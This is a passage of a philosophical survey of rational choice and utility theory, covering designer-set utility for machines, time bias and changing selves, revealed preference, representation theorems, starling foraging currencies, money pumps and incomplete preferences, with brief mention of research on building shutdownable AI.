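Stanovich and West think that quick, automatic thinking closely tracks genetic fitness, while slower, analytic thinking serves the person. Their evidence includes a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if P, then Q". The logically correct cards are P and not-Q. In one version, only 17 of 214 people chose them, and those 17 averaged 1,270 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, against 1,187 for the others. When the rule was about under-age drinking, where instinct and logic should lead to the same cards, 143 of 215 people were right and the gap in average scores shrank to 36 points. These figures fit the theory but are only indirect evidence for it. They show that people with higher test scores are more likely to give the textbook answer, but not that this answer serves those people's own goals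 or that the common answer served anybody's genes. Contraception is a simpler example of people pursuing their own goals at the expense of genetic fitness.

If this is right, one popular defence of human rationality fails. Zilhão reconstructs it as the argument that natural creatures are B-rational, that B-rationality implies E-rationality in sophisticated creatures, and that humans are therefore E-rational. The first premise is doubtful for humans, because they use contraception. Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that people consistently maximise fitness, which few people have ever aimed to do.

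### Measures that a designer sets

A machine can be good or bad at its job without wanting anything. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian define a utility function over whole histories of the world and treat it as external to the agent. The function specifies the designer's problem, and the program may or may not contain a copy of it. Their example is a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to bins. Its designers want accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams.

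Suppose the post office gives 1 point for a letter in the right bin, 0 for a letter that the machine rejects and a clerk sorts by hand, and −4 for a letter in the wrong bin. The machine gives its reading of a badly written postcode a 70% chance of being right. Sending the letter on scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5 on average, so the machine should reject it. If a wrong bin scores −1 instead, sending the letter on scores 0.4, so the machine should send it. The machine should send a letter on only if the chance is at least 80% under the first measure or 50% under the second, and nothing inside the machine shows which measure is correct.

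Now suppose a programmer gave the machine an internal score, with a point for every letter sorted on time and no penalty for errors. It would send on every doubtful letter, maximising its internal function but scoring badly on the post office's. Whether "a rational machine maximises its utility" is true of this machine depends on which function is meant, so a definition meant for artefacts has to say whether "its" refers to the function in the program or to the standard its makers judge it by.

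Institutions raise the same question, but the people inside them have preferences too. Suppose that closing a village post office benefits the treasury by 3 and harms the villagers by 4, on a scale both accept. An agency chartered to minimise public spending should close it, while one chartered to maximise total utility should keep it open. The formula for expected utility does not determine which charter the agency ought to have had.

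People disagree about whose utility a machine should maximise when it advises people or acts for them. A common answer is that it should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, some combination of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject both versions. They argue that combining people's stated preferences may not track their welfare, and that it is unclear what serving one person's preferences means when these change or conflict. For example, if a smoker asks her assistant in the morning not to order cigarettes and in the evening tells it to order some, matching her preferences gives it no single instruction.

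Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. This works well for the letter sorter, whose role is narrow and familiar. It helps less with a general assistant, because the negotiators have their own preferences and somebody has to decide who takes part and how much weight each participant gets. Still, a negotiated standard could settle what the assistant should do about the cigarettes, which the smoker's preferences could not.

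### The person who will live with the result

The smoker would have the same problem if she had no assistant and were looking after only herself. Whether her later preferences count is partly a question about time. For someone who aims at her own welfare, the question is simpler: must she care equally about every part of her future?

The self-interest theory holds that a rational person must care equally about all parts of her future. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, tests it on an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares less about a pain the further off it is, and so will put off a mild pain now even if that means a much worse one later. A defender of the theory can't criticise him just because later pains hurt as much as present ones, since other people's pains hurt as much as his own and the theory lets him give those less weight. The defender needs some other reason why it should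 matter who suffers but not when.

Parfit adds a case in which most people do care when pain happens. You wake up in hospital, unable to remember the last day. Either you had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or you will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope it was the ten hours. Parfit argues that our inability to change the past doesn't justify caring less about it, since a prisoner who knows he can't avoid being tortured this afternoon would still be greatly relieved to have it behind him. This makes it hard to hold that timing never matters, though it doesn't show that Proximus is sensible. One could also take the parallel the other way and conclude that other people's pains should count in full. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, still finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common view that some of these biases are rational and others are not.

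Proximus disagrees with his later self about timing, but a later self may also value different things. Hedden holds that, for judging rationality, your earlier and later selves are related in the same kind of way as two different people. On this view, what you will want at sixty has no special authority over you today, though you may care about it as you may care about what a friend wants. You might also have reason to think that your older self will know better, but then you would be deferring to him or her as an expert. For beliefs, *Time-slice rationality* explicitly replaces deference to your later self with deference to experts. Others disagree, and *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* describes the main split. Objectivists typically think that a fact that will give you a reason in ten years gives you one now. Among those who base reasons on desires, some count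 only present desires, and others think that rationality makes future reasons count now.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a case that seems to count against using present values alone. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. If only his present tastes count, the trip looks well worth the £50. A defender of present preferences can reply that Erik already wants his ninety-year-old self to have a good day by the standards he will have then, and so will keep his £50. That seems right about most people. But the reply depends on Erik caring about himself at ninety, and if he doesn't, the defender has to accept that he can rationally pay for the trip.

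Relying on the later self's preferences is no safer. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, so it seems obvious that she should wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait, because waiting would have meant a different child. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Later approval may show only that the act changed the person, which is also why L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein doubt that it can justify nudging people into such choices.

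Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of selves and take a weighted average of their utilities. His main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work in conservation. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and she would find police work frustrating. If she joins the police, however, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Some figures for her might be:

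| | Present self | Later self, after taking that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 7 | 7 |
| Police | 3 | 8 |

If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, conservation scores 7 and the police scores 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w, so the police scores higher only if w is below 0.2. Conservation scores higher if only Aneri's present values count, and also if both selves count equally, which gives the police 5.5. The police scores higher if only the later self counts, or if the selves are weighted by time and Aneri expects to spend one year with her present values and thirty with the new ones.

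That assumes her values are certain to change. If there is an 80% chance that they will, and otherwise she stays frustrated at 3, the later figure for the police falls to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. Conservation then wins if the present self gets any weight.

Past selves could have weights as well. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but now cares only about physics, and on the same day she is offered a place in a band and a place at university. Few people would tell her to join the band for the sake of what she used to want. It is natural to give abandoned values zero weight, but this makes it harder to make the case for counting future values, since both are values the same person holds at times other than now.

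A weighted average also needs a common scale, as the total for Ann and her husband did. If w is 0.25, conservation beats the police by 7 to 6.75, but doubling all the later figures puts the police ahead by 12.75 to 12.25. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of comparing utilities between selves. This is easier in some ways than comparing utilities between strangers, since Aneri and her later self will share memories and probably many tastes, but shared tastes don't help with the values that have changed.

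Paul's more basic objection is that some experiences, such as having a first child, may not only change what a person values but also be impossible to imagine properly beforehand. Aneri would then have no way of knowing the 8 in the table. She could treat it as one more uncertainty and ask police officers how they find the work. Paul doubts that someone who relies on other people's reports to settle a choice about her own life is choosing authentically. That may be a real loss, but it is hard to see why it would make the choice irrational.

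## What fixes the utility function

Aneri's present self had a utility of 7 for conservation work and 3 for the police. Decision theorists give two accounts of what makes these figures hers. On the first, the figures summarise her preferences, and on the strictest version of this account her preferences are only a pattern in what she chooses. If she would choose conservation over the police, and her choices among lotteries over these and other jobs would fit the figures, then 7 and 3 are correct whatever goes on in her head. On the second account, the figures measure how strongly she wants each thing, and her choices are evidence of this but can mislead. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, reports that Bermúdez calls the two accounts the operational and the substantive understanding of utility, while Buchak calls them formalism and psychological realism. Plainer names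 are the "summary reading" and the "mental reading".

### Choices first or attitudes first

Economists moved towards the summary reading in the 1930s. According to Hammond's *Rationality in Economics*, John Hicks and Roy Allen removed measurable utility from the theory of consumer demand in 1934, keeping only the ranking. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from people's purchases and asking whether any ranking could explain them. In 1967 Sydney Afriat devised a procedure that answers this question for a finite record of what someone bought and at what prices.

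A small example shows how such a test works. In the first week coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and Dora spends £10 on four coffees and two teas. She could have bought two coffees and four teas for £8, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. In the second week coffee costs £1 and tea £2. She spends £10 on two coffees and four teas, though the first basket would have cost only £8. No single preference ranking fits both purchases if more is always better than less.

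The summary reading is attractive because it needs only public evidence and makes no claims about anyone's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh as recent defenders of revealed preference, at least in empirical economics, but most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. The two views differ when someone has no opinion on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. If she has to pick, her choice ranks the options on the revealed preference view, but on the judgement view she may have had no preference at all.

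The readings also differ over whether utilities can explain a choice. Suppose someone says Ann took her umbrella because taking it had the higher expected utility. On the summary reading this explains nothing, since the utilities just describe her preferences, including this one. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* contrasts this order, in which preferences come first and utilities afterwards, with one that Peterson introduced in 2004, in which the agent starts from probabilities and utilities. Advice seems to need Peterson's order, because if Ann has not chosen yet, she cannot learn what to do from her choices unless she extrapolates from simpler ones she is already sure about.

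### What the theorem gives and what it leaves out

A representation theorem fixes an agent's utility function except for its scale and zero point. If u represents Ann's preferences, so does 2u + 3. Where u assigns 0 to getting wet, 5 to carrying the umbrella and 10 to being dry with her hands free, 2u + 3 assigns 3, 13 and 23. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, but the ratios between the utilities change, so the fact that 10 is twice 5 means nothing.

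This uniqueness holds only among functions whose values are averaged to rank acts. A woman might want the three outcomes with strengths 25, 0 and 100 but rank acts by the average of the square roots of those numbers. She would choose exactly as Ann does at every chance of rain, so the theorem would assign her utilities of 5, 0 and 10. No choice she made about umbrellas could reveal that these are not the strengths of her desires.

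Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against relying on the theorems because representing an agent in some way doesn't make the agent that way. One can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, they say, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is hit on the head and wakes with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, but they no longer describe what he wants.

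One might object that nobody could be in that state, because what we want and what we prefer are too closely tied. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a premise to the theorem, and they ask whether that premise is an empirical claim about people or true by definition.

The empirical claim fits people's behaviour poorly. Feelings can stop us from acting on our beliefs. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism*, an earlier draft of the paper, adds the example of shoppers who drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Perhaps these shoppers get a special thrill from a large percentage off. But if utility has to include every impulse and habit strong enough to move someone, it is just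 whatever remains of her preferences after we remove her beliefs, and it is trivial that she maximises it.

Claiming only that the theorem's function approximates people's desires doesn't help much, because other models of choice approximate them better. Nobody has evidence about creatures whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions, so there is also no evidence that the function would describe our desires if our preferences met them. Meacham and Weisberg compare this second claim to asserting that we would have no bodily desires if we were perfect utilitarians.

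Suppose instead that "utility" just means the number that the theorem assigns. People whose preferences break the conditions then have no utilities, and everyone else maximises theirs automatically, so there is no point in telling either group to maximise. The draft's Jones wants nothing more than to drink the old whisky in front of him, yet pours it down the sink. The theorem alone gives no grounds for criticising him, just as it gave none for criticising Ann when she left her umbrella at home. Saying that people ought to choose *as if* they maximised doesn't help, because it only repeats the demand that their preferences meet the conditions.

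These objections succeed against anyone who expects the theorem alone to show that people have utilities or that they ought to maximise them. They do less harm to an economist who wants a compact description of many purchases and doesn't suppose that utility is in the shoppers' heads. Meacham and Weisberg would treat utility as an everyday notion of desire that psychologists can make more precise. On this reading utility is mental, and there can be evidence for it beyond the choices themselves. They remark that the time people take over a bet can reflect how far apart their degrees of belief are. The same should be true of desires, so if Aneri agonised for a month over the two jobs, that would be a reason to doubt that her utilities for them were as far apart as 7 and 3.

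Wedgwood notes another difference, which arises because the theorems need preferences over an infinite range of options, most of which nobody has ever considered. Someone who lacks some of those preferences has no unique utility function on the summary reading, but she may well have one on the mental reading, though the theorems cannot establish this.

### Making any behaviour fit

The summary reading has a worse problem if anything can count as an outcome. Suppose Ann carries her umbrella on a sunny Monday, leaves it at home on a rainy Tuesday and throws it in the river on Wednesday. A theorist can show, as follows, that she maximised utility.

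1. Let each outcome be a complete record of the three days, including what Ann did.
2. Give utility 1 to every record in which she does what she actually did, and 0 to all the others.
3. Compare her options. Whatever the weather, doing what she did produces a record with utility 1, so its expected utility is 1. Any other course of action has an expected utility of 0.
4. Conclude that she chose the best option each day.

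The argument is valid, but it would have been valid whatever Ann had done. It can't predict what she will do on Thursday, because the theorist must see what she does before knowing which records get the 1. If the theorist instead gives 0 to what she did and 1 to everything else, the same three days show her consistently minimising. Hammond complains that if rationality requires only consistency with some ranking, it no longer restricts what it is reasonable to maximise, and he adds that "one should not minimize what it is rational to maximize". Egoism by definition, which Sen attacked, seems certain because it also lets the theorist choose the numbers afterwards.

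The first step did the damage. Go back to Ann's three original outcomes and write c for the utility of carrying the umbrella, w for getting wet and d for being dry with free hands. Suppose she takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% and leaves it when the chance is 70%. If she maximises expected utility, the first choice requires

c ≥ 0.3w + 0.7d

and the second requires

0.7w + 0.3d ≥ c.

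Together they give 0.7w + 0.3d ≥ 0.3w + 0.7d, which simplifies to w ≥ d. She would have to like a soaking at least as much as staying dry with her hands free. So with these outcomes we can learn something from her choices, and if we know that she hates getting wet, we can conclude that she is not maximising any function of the three outcomes. We would have to know that from something other than these two choices, for example because she told us.

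### Redescribing the outcomes

However, we cannot simply insist on short descriptions, as the case of coffee and beer showed. In an example from research on animal choice, a diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. If the options are described without the time, her preferences run in a circle and no utility function can represent them.

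The circle disappears once the descriptions include the time:

| Time | What she prefers | What she passes over |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | lamb at 7.00: 3 | ice cream at 7.00: 1 |
| 8.00 | ice cream at 8.00: 3 | coffee at 8.00: 1 |
| 8.10 | coffee at 8.10: 3 | lamb at 8.10: 1 |

There are now six outcomes instead of three, and none appears twice. Nobody would object to this, since her appetite has changed in between. But the same device would make anyone's preferences consistent, even if they went round in circles for no reason, which is the problem Berg and Gigerenzer raised with their apples. It would also make Dora's preferences consistent if first-week coffee and second-week coffee were different goods.

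Sen gives a harder case, in which a guest is too polite to take the largest piece of cake. She takes the medium piece when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. This looks inconsistent, because removing a piece she didn't choose has changed her choice between the other two. The inconsistency disappears if we describe each piece by its rank among those offered. She then chooses the second largest of three over the largest and the smallest, and the second largest of two over the largest.

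In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) accept that redescribing the outcomes saves the consistency condition, but they object to how it does so. The condition compares what someone picks from a menu with what she picks when some of its options are removed. If the options are redescribed so that the second menu is no longer a subset of the first, the condition no longer applies, and any choice would satisfy it.

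In 1991, John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Hunger makes it rational to care whether the lamb comes before or after dinner, and good manners make it rational to care whether a piece of cake is the last big one. But someone might prefer a red pen to a blue one, the blue one to a green one, and the green one to the red one, and explain that a red pen beside a green pen is not the same thing as a red pen beside a blue pen. If she has no reason to care which pen is beside it, the red pen is the same outcome in both cases under Broome's rule, and her preferences are still circular.

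The rule requires somebody to judge which differences it is rational to care about. The consistency conditions appealed to many people because they seemed to avoid such judgements. Someone who holds that no preference between outcomes is irrational in itself will count every difference, and the rule will then exclude nothing. Even for those who are willing to judge, it is not always easy. Suppose a theatregoer pays £2 extra to avoid seat 13 because he dislikes the number, though he doesn't believe it is unlucky. Most people would allow his preference, but it is not obvious why they should allow his and not that of the woman with the pens.

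The alternative is to distinguish two outcomes whenever the agent prefers one to the other. This avoids judging her, but it is awkward for anyone who infers preferences from choices. No menu can offer the guest both "the medium piece when there is a larger one" and "the medium piece when there isn't", since the larger piece is either available or not. An observer would have to ask her whether she prefers one to the other, or infer it from a theory of what she cares about.

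Such a theory can regain some content without a prior judgement about what is rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he would try to keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. In the cake example, suppose the pieces have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and the guest's utility is the size of her piece, minus 4 if it is the largest on offer. From three pieces she gets 1, 2 or −1, so she takes the medium one. From the two smaller pieces she gets 1 or −2, so she takes the small one. The function also predicts that she will take the 3 from pieces of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it is wrong if she takes the 2.

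Baccelli and Mongin likewise want theorists to develop a redescription with the tools of decision theory before relying on it. They find that even a redescription developed this way defends the condition only trivially in Sen's cases. That seems right, but the guest's utility function is still a testable claim about her.

### Walking or flying for food

Another way to keep the definition from being empty is to name a measurable quantity in advance. Hammond's simplest example is a football team that wants to score more goals than its opponents. Money fails as the quantity for people, though it is the obvious candidate. Wedgwood points out that if people maximised expected money, nobody would buy insurance for more than its expected payout, so insurers could not stay in business. Energy looks more promising for a foraging bird, but there are several ways to count it.

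*To walk or to fly?* (Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik, 2001) tested three of these "currencies" on four wild-caught starlings. The birds could get food by walking, which used little energy but brought food slowly, or by flying, which used a lot of energy but brought food quickly. The experimenters set the amount of flight needed for one reward at 11 values. At each value, they adjusted the amount of walking needed for a reward until the bird was indifferent between the two methods. Each currency predicts a different point of indifference.

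To see why, suppose that a reward contains 12 units of energy, that flying for it takes 10 seconds and burns 7 units, and that walking burns 0.1 units a second. (These figures are made up to keep the sums easy.)

| Currency | Formula | Score for flying | Walking time with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross rate | energy gained ÷ time | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 | 10 seconds |
| Net rate | (energy gained − energy spent) ÷ time | (12 − 7) ÷ 10 = 0.5 | 20 seconds |
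| Efficiency | energy gained ÷ energy spent | 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7 | 70 seconds |

A bird that maximised gross rate would ignore the energy used in flight and start flying as soon as walking took more than 10 seconds. One that maximised efficiency would ignore time, and would walk for 70 seconds for a net gain of 5 units even when it could gain the same 5 units in 10 seconds by flying. If the bird switches to flying when walking takes about 20 seconds, it is behaving as though it maximised net rate.

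*To walk or to fly?* found that net rate predicted the birds' actual points of indifference much better than the other two currencies did, in both their general pattern and their values. But the birds foraged for only a fraction of the available time, and none of the three currencies could explain when they foraged and when they rested. In the made-up example, resting brings in no energy and still burns some, so a bird that maximised its net rate over the whole day would never stop while food was worth the effort. The paper suggests that the danger from predators may differ between resting and foraging but hardly at all between walking and flying, and that the birds' behaviour may also reflect the fixed, predictable amounts of work in the experiment.

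The experimenters concluded that starlings maximise their net rate of energy gain because, of the three functions they proposed, that one matched the behaviour. If efficiency had matched better, they would have concluded that starlings maximise efficiency, and no result would have led them to conclude that starlings maximise nothing. To that extent, they used the behaviour to choose the function that was supposed to explain it.

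This is still far from assigning 1 to whatever the bird does. Each formula was fixed before the birds chose, each ruled out most of the possible results, and one formula had to fit at all 11 flight costs. There was also already a reason to use a rate. *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) explains that classical foraging models assume animals maximise their long-term rate of intake because doing so minimises lost opportunities. A function chosen to fit one set of choices also gains support when it predicts another, and before the 2001 experiment, Bautista and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal Foraging and Beyond*, had found that starlings' preferences between walking and flying fitted net rate and not efficiency.

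The explanation of resting does not have that support yet. Adding a term for predators after seeing the birds rest makes the utility function fit their behaviour, but some added term nearly always will. One could test the explanation by first predicting how much the birds' resting should change, then making an aviary seem more or less dangerous without changing the food or the work.

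## Deciding how consistent preferences must be

Whether a utility function summarises preferences or measures desires, a single function can represent someone's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. If someone neither prefers one of two options nor counts them as equally good, no function can represent that either, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater. So anyone who maximises a utility function meets both conditions, but it does not follow that anyone who violates them is irrational.

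*What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) discusses three arguments for transitivity that Paul Anand tried to rebut in 1993. One is that intransitive preferences are a logical mistake. Anand replied that this assumes preferences can't change when options are added or removed. Another, from Donald Davidson, is that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". Anand instead compared preference to results in a league, where the top team may regularly lose to a much lower one whose style of play works well against it. Neither comparison proves much, since the dispute is about which of the two preference resembles. The third argument, the money pump, is meant to show that intransitive preferences harm the person who has them.

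### Three swaps at £1 each

Ella has won a week in an attic flat, and the agency lets winners swap it for a bungalow or a cottage. She compares the three on view, space and quiet.

| | View | Space | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | best | middle | worst |
| Bungalow | middle | worst | best |
| Cottage | worst | best | middle |

She prefers whichever of any two places is better in two of the three respects. This sensible-sounding rule makes her prefer the attic to the bungalow, the bungalow to the cottage, and the cottage to the attic.

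The agency charges £1 a swap. On Monday Ella pays £1 to exchange the attic for the cottage, on Tuesday £1 to exchange the cottage for the bungalow, and on Wednesday £1 to exchange the bungalow for the attic. She has the flat she started with and is £3 poorer, although she preferred each swap to staying put. The argument needs several assumptions:

- Her preferences stay the same throughout. Critics object that rationality does not require this over a lifetime, but three swaps could take three minutes.
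- The fee is too small to reverse any of her preferences.
- She cares only about where she stays and what she has paid. If she enjoys swapping, she got something for her £3.
- Her preference between two places settles what she does, whatever else is or was on offer.
- She counts paying £3 for nothing as a loss.
- She doesn't see what is coming, or seeing it doesn't help.

Wlodek Rabinowicz constructed a pump that works even on people who look ahead. Suppose Ella knows that the agency will make one offer on each of the three days, always the next swap in the circle from wherever she is. On Wednesday she will accept, because every swap leads to a place she prefers. On Tuesday, if she still has the attic, accepting will leave her with the bungalow for £2 and refusing with the cottage for £1, so she will accept. If she has the cottage, accepting will leave her with the attic for £3 and refusing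 with the bungalow for £2, so she will also accept. This means that on Monday she is choosing between the attic for £3 and the bungalow for £2. She prefers the attic, accepts, and ends up paying £3 for the flat she already had.

In his essay *Rational Choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a way to avoid this. Suppose that, if Ella could choose among all four possible outcomes at once, she would be content with any except the attic for £3. On Monday she can see that only accepting could lead there, because after refusing she would have at most two swaps left. So she refuses. She still looks ahead, but she compares each outcome with all the others instead of with one at a time.

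A critic will say that she has ignored her own preference for the attic at £3 over the bungalow at £2. Ahmed replies that nobody could persuade her that this was a mistake, since she is happy with the outcome. That seems right, but the escape works by giving up the assumption that her pairwise preferences settle what she does, so we can no longer infer from them what she will choose when more than two outcomes are possible.

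### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is easier to doubt. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) imagine someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and she has no exact rate for trading pay against fulfilment. She has no preference between the two careers, but she might just be indifferent. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary tests this. She prefers law with the raise to law without it, so if she had been indifferent between law and poetry, she would now prefer law. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

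One reply is that Fay has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. That would mean there is an exact salary at which law overtakes poetry for her, even though nothing she thinks, feels or does seems to fix it. Another reply is that her choice will settle the matter, because she has to pick something. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently the next time. An observer who assumes that her preferences are complete will then think she is irrational.

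The main argument against gaps is another series of trades. Fay has the law firm's offer, with the raise. Someone offers to swap it for a post as a poet, and someone else then offers to swap that post for the law job without the raise. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she has given up $1,000 a year for nothing. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, conclude that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than another available strategy. However, Fay can refuse either swap without acting against her preferences, which Ella could not do with hers. Francis and Gustafsson note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

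Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality protects Fay without filling the gaps in her preferences. Under this rule, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at any earlier stage. The article defends a proposal that relies on such gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down.

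At the start Fay has three plans: keep law with the raise, swap to poetry and stay there, or swap twice. Swapping twice ends in law without the raise, which is worse than keeping what she has, so she rules it out. She may choose either of the other plans. Suppose she swaps to poetry. When the second offer arrives, she has no preference between poetry and law without the raise. But law without the raise is worse than law with the raise, which she could have kept, so under the rule she stays a poet. She never has to act against a preference, because the rule only decides between options that she doesn't rank. Petersen shows that agents who follow it never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, including in a broad class of cases with uncertainty. Their preferences must not contain a cycle with a strict preference in it, so the result does not cover Ella.

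In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that once Fay has picked her plan, she behaves as though her preferences were complete. That is true if we see only this one history. Petersen answered that no complete ranking predicts her other choices. Fay avoids plain law when she is offered law, law with the raise, and poetry, and indifference between the last two would explain that. But if she were indifferent, she would certainly take poetry with a $1,000 grant when the options were that, poetry alone, and law with the raise. In fact, she may still take law with the raise. Petersen's reply works, though the rule requires Fay to remember what she has turned down. Someone who knew only her preferences and her present options couldn't tell her whether to go back to law.

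### Maximising with several functions

If Fay's preferences are incomplete, she has no single function to maximise. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that dropping completeness from a standard list of conditions leaves a convex set of expected utilities, which is a set that includes every weighted average of its members. Fay prefers one thing to another when all the functions in the set agree. Her set might consist of these two functions and all the averages of them:

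| | Law | Poetry | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that stresses pay | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Function that stresses fulfilment | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose an extra $1,000 adds 1 to any career's score on both functions. Law with the raise scores 11 and 5, which is higher than law without it on both functions but higher than poetry on only one.

"Choose the best" is now ambiguous. If the rule excludes only options that some rival beats on every function, Fay may become a journalist, because neither law nor poetry beats journalism on both. If the rule is to choose something that at least one function ranks first, journalism is excluded. It doesn't come first on any weighted average of the two rows either, since law or poetry always scores at least 7. A definition that allows incomplete preferences must therefore specify the rule.

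Suppose one gamble gives Fay law if a coin lands heads and poetry if it lands tails. A second gives her poetry plus $1,000 on heads and law plus $1,000 on tails. The first averages 7 on both functions and the second averages 8, so she should prefer the second. Yet however the coin lands, she does not prefer what the second gamble gives her to what the first would have given her. Francis and Gustafsson still defend taking the second. Both gambles offer the same chances of law and of poetry, so considerations of fulfilment cancel out, leaving the extra money as a reason to choose the second. Their argument is persuasive, and it means that a gap in preferences between outcomes need not produce a gap in preferences between gambles.

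A simpler device is to give each option a lower and an upper utility. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) do this in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, using a model that they apply to Ohio's 2018 mid-term elections. This won't work for Fay if one option counts as better only when its whole range lies above the other's. The range for law with the raise would have to lie wholly above the range for law, and the range for poetry with the grant wholly above the range for poetry. But then the range for at least one of the improved careers would also lie wholly above the range for the other career without its improvement, which would remove the gap in her preferences.

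### Ahmed's stability definition

Ahmed's answer to the money pump is part of a general definition of rational choice. Its aim is that anyone who counts as irrational can see, by her own standards, what is wrong. Your choices are rational if no sequence of decisions could lead you to an outcome that you would not have chosen from all those available at the start. In symbols, for every sequence T,

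C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*)

where T\* is the set of all outcomes the sequence could lead to, C(T\*) contains those you would accept in a straight choice among them, and C\*(T) contains those your own choices might lead you to.

Suppose you always take the larger of two amounts of wine, but would choose one glass if you could have none, one or two. At a party the host offers you a glass and, if you take it, a second. If you take the first you will end up drinking two, and if you refuse it you will have none. So C(T\*) contains only one glass, and C\*(T) does not contain it. Only your own choices prevented you from having one glass. If you could have foreseen those choices, you would have agreed to an offer beforehand to limit you to one, even though the offer gave you no new outcome.

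Under this definition, whether Ella's cycle makes her choices irrational depends on which places she would accept if she could choose from all three. Suppose she must first pick one of two brochures, one listing the attic and the cottage, the other the bungalow and the cottage. She would take the cottage from the first and the bungalow from the second. If the attic is the only place she would accept out of all three, her choices are irrational, because she would not end up with it whichever brochure she picked, even though the first lists it.

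Suppose that she would accept either the attic or the bungalow out of all three. She can open the second brochure and take the bungalow. No matter how the agency divides up the three places, at least one menu includes the bungalow, and from any menu that does, she picks a place she would have accepted out of all three. So she can always get a place she would have accepted, and her cycle can be part of a rational pattern of choice.

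Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer supports allowing intransitive preferences. Once a week for 100 weeks, a man can accept $10,000 for a permanent increase in pain that is too small to notice. He accepts every time and ends up a millionaire in constant agony, an outcome he would never have chosen from the full range of options at the start. If rationality requires transitivity, his preferences were irrational from the beginning, although each one seems natural. Ahmed can say that nothing was wrong with his preferences and that his mistake was to accept every offer.

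On the other hand, Ahmed's definition is very lenient towards people who are easily satisfied. In Ahmed's example, the self-torturer would accept any level but the highest out of the full range, so he may rationally stop at level 99. Similarly, if Ella would accept the attic for £3 out of her four outcomes, the agency can take her £3 without her choices being irrational, even if she would keep the money in a straight choice between paying and not paying. She is also willing to take the bungalow when the cottage is available, but insists on the attic when the cottage isn't available. Ahmed grants that this is odd but denies that it is irrational. Ahmed also admits it is odd that, under uncertainty, the definition requires something close to the independence condition but apparently not transitivity.

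Anyone who maximises a single utility function is stable in Ahmed's sense, but a person can be stable without maximising anything, as is the Ella who would accept two of the three places. Stability seems a better test than transitivity for criticising people by their own standards. A theorist who needs a utility function still has to assume transitivity, but can present it as a condition for the theory to apply. This is close to Veit's view that transitivity suits some models and not others.

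### Hummingbirds and a third flower

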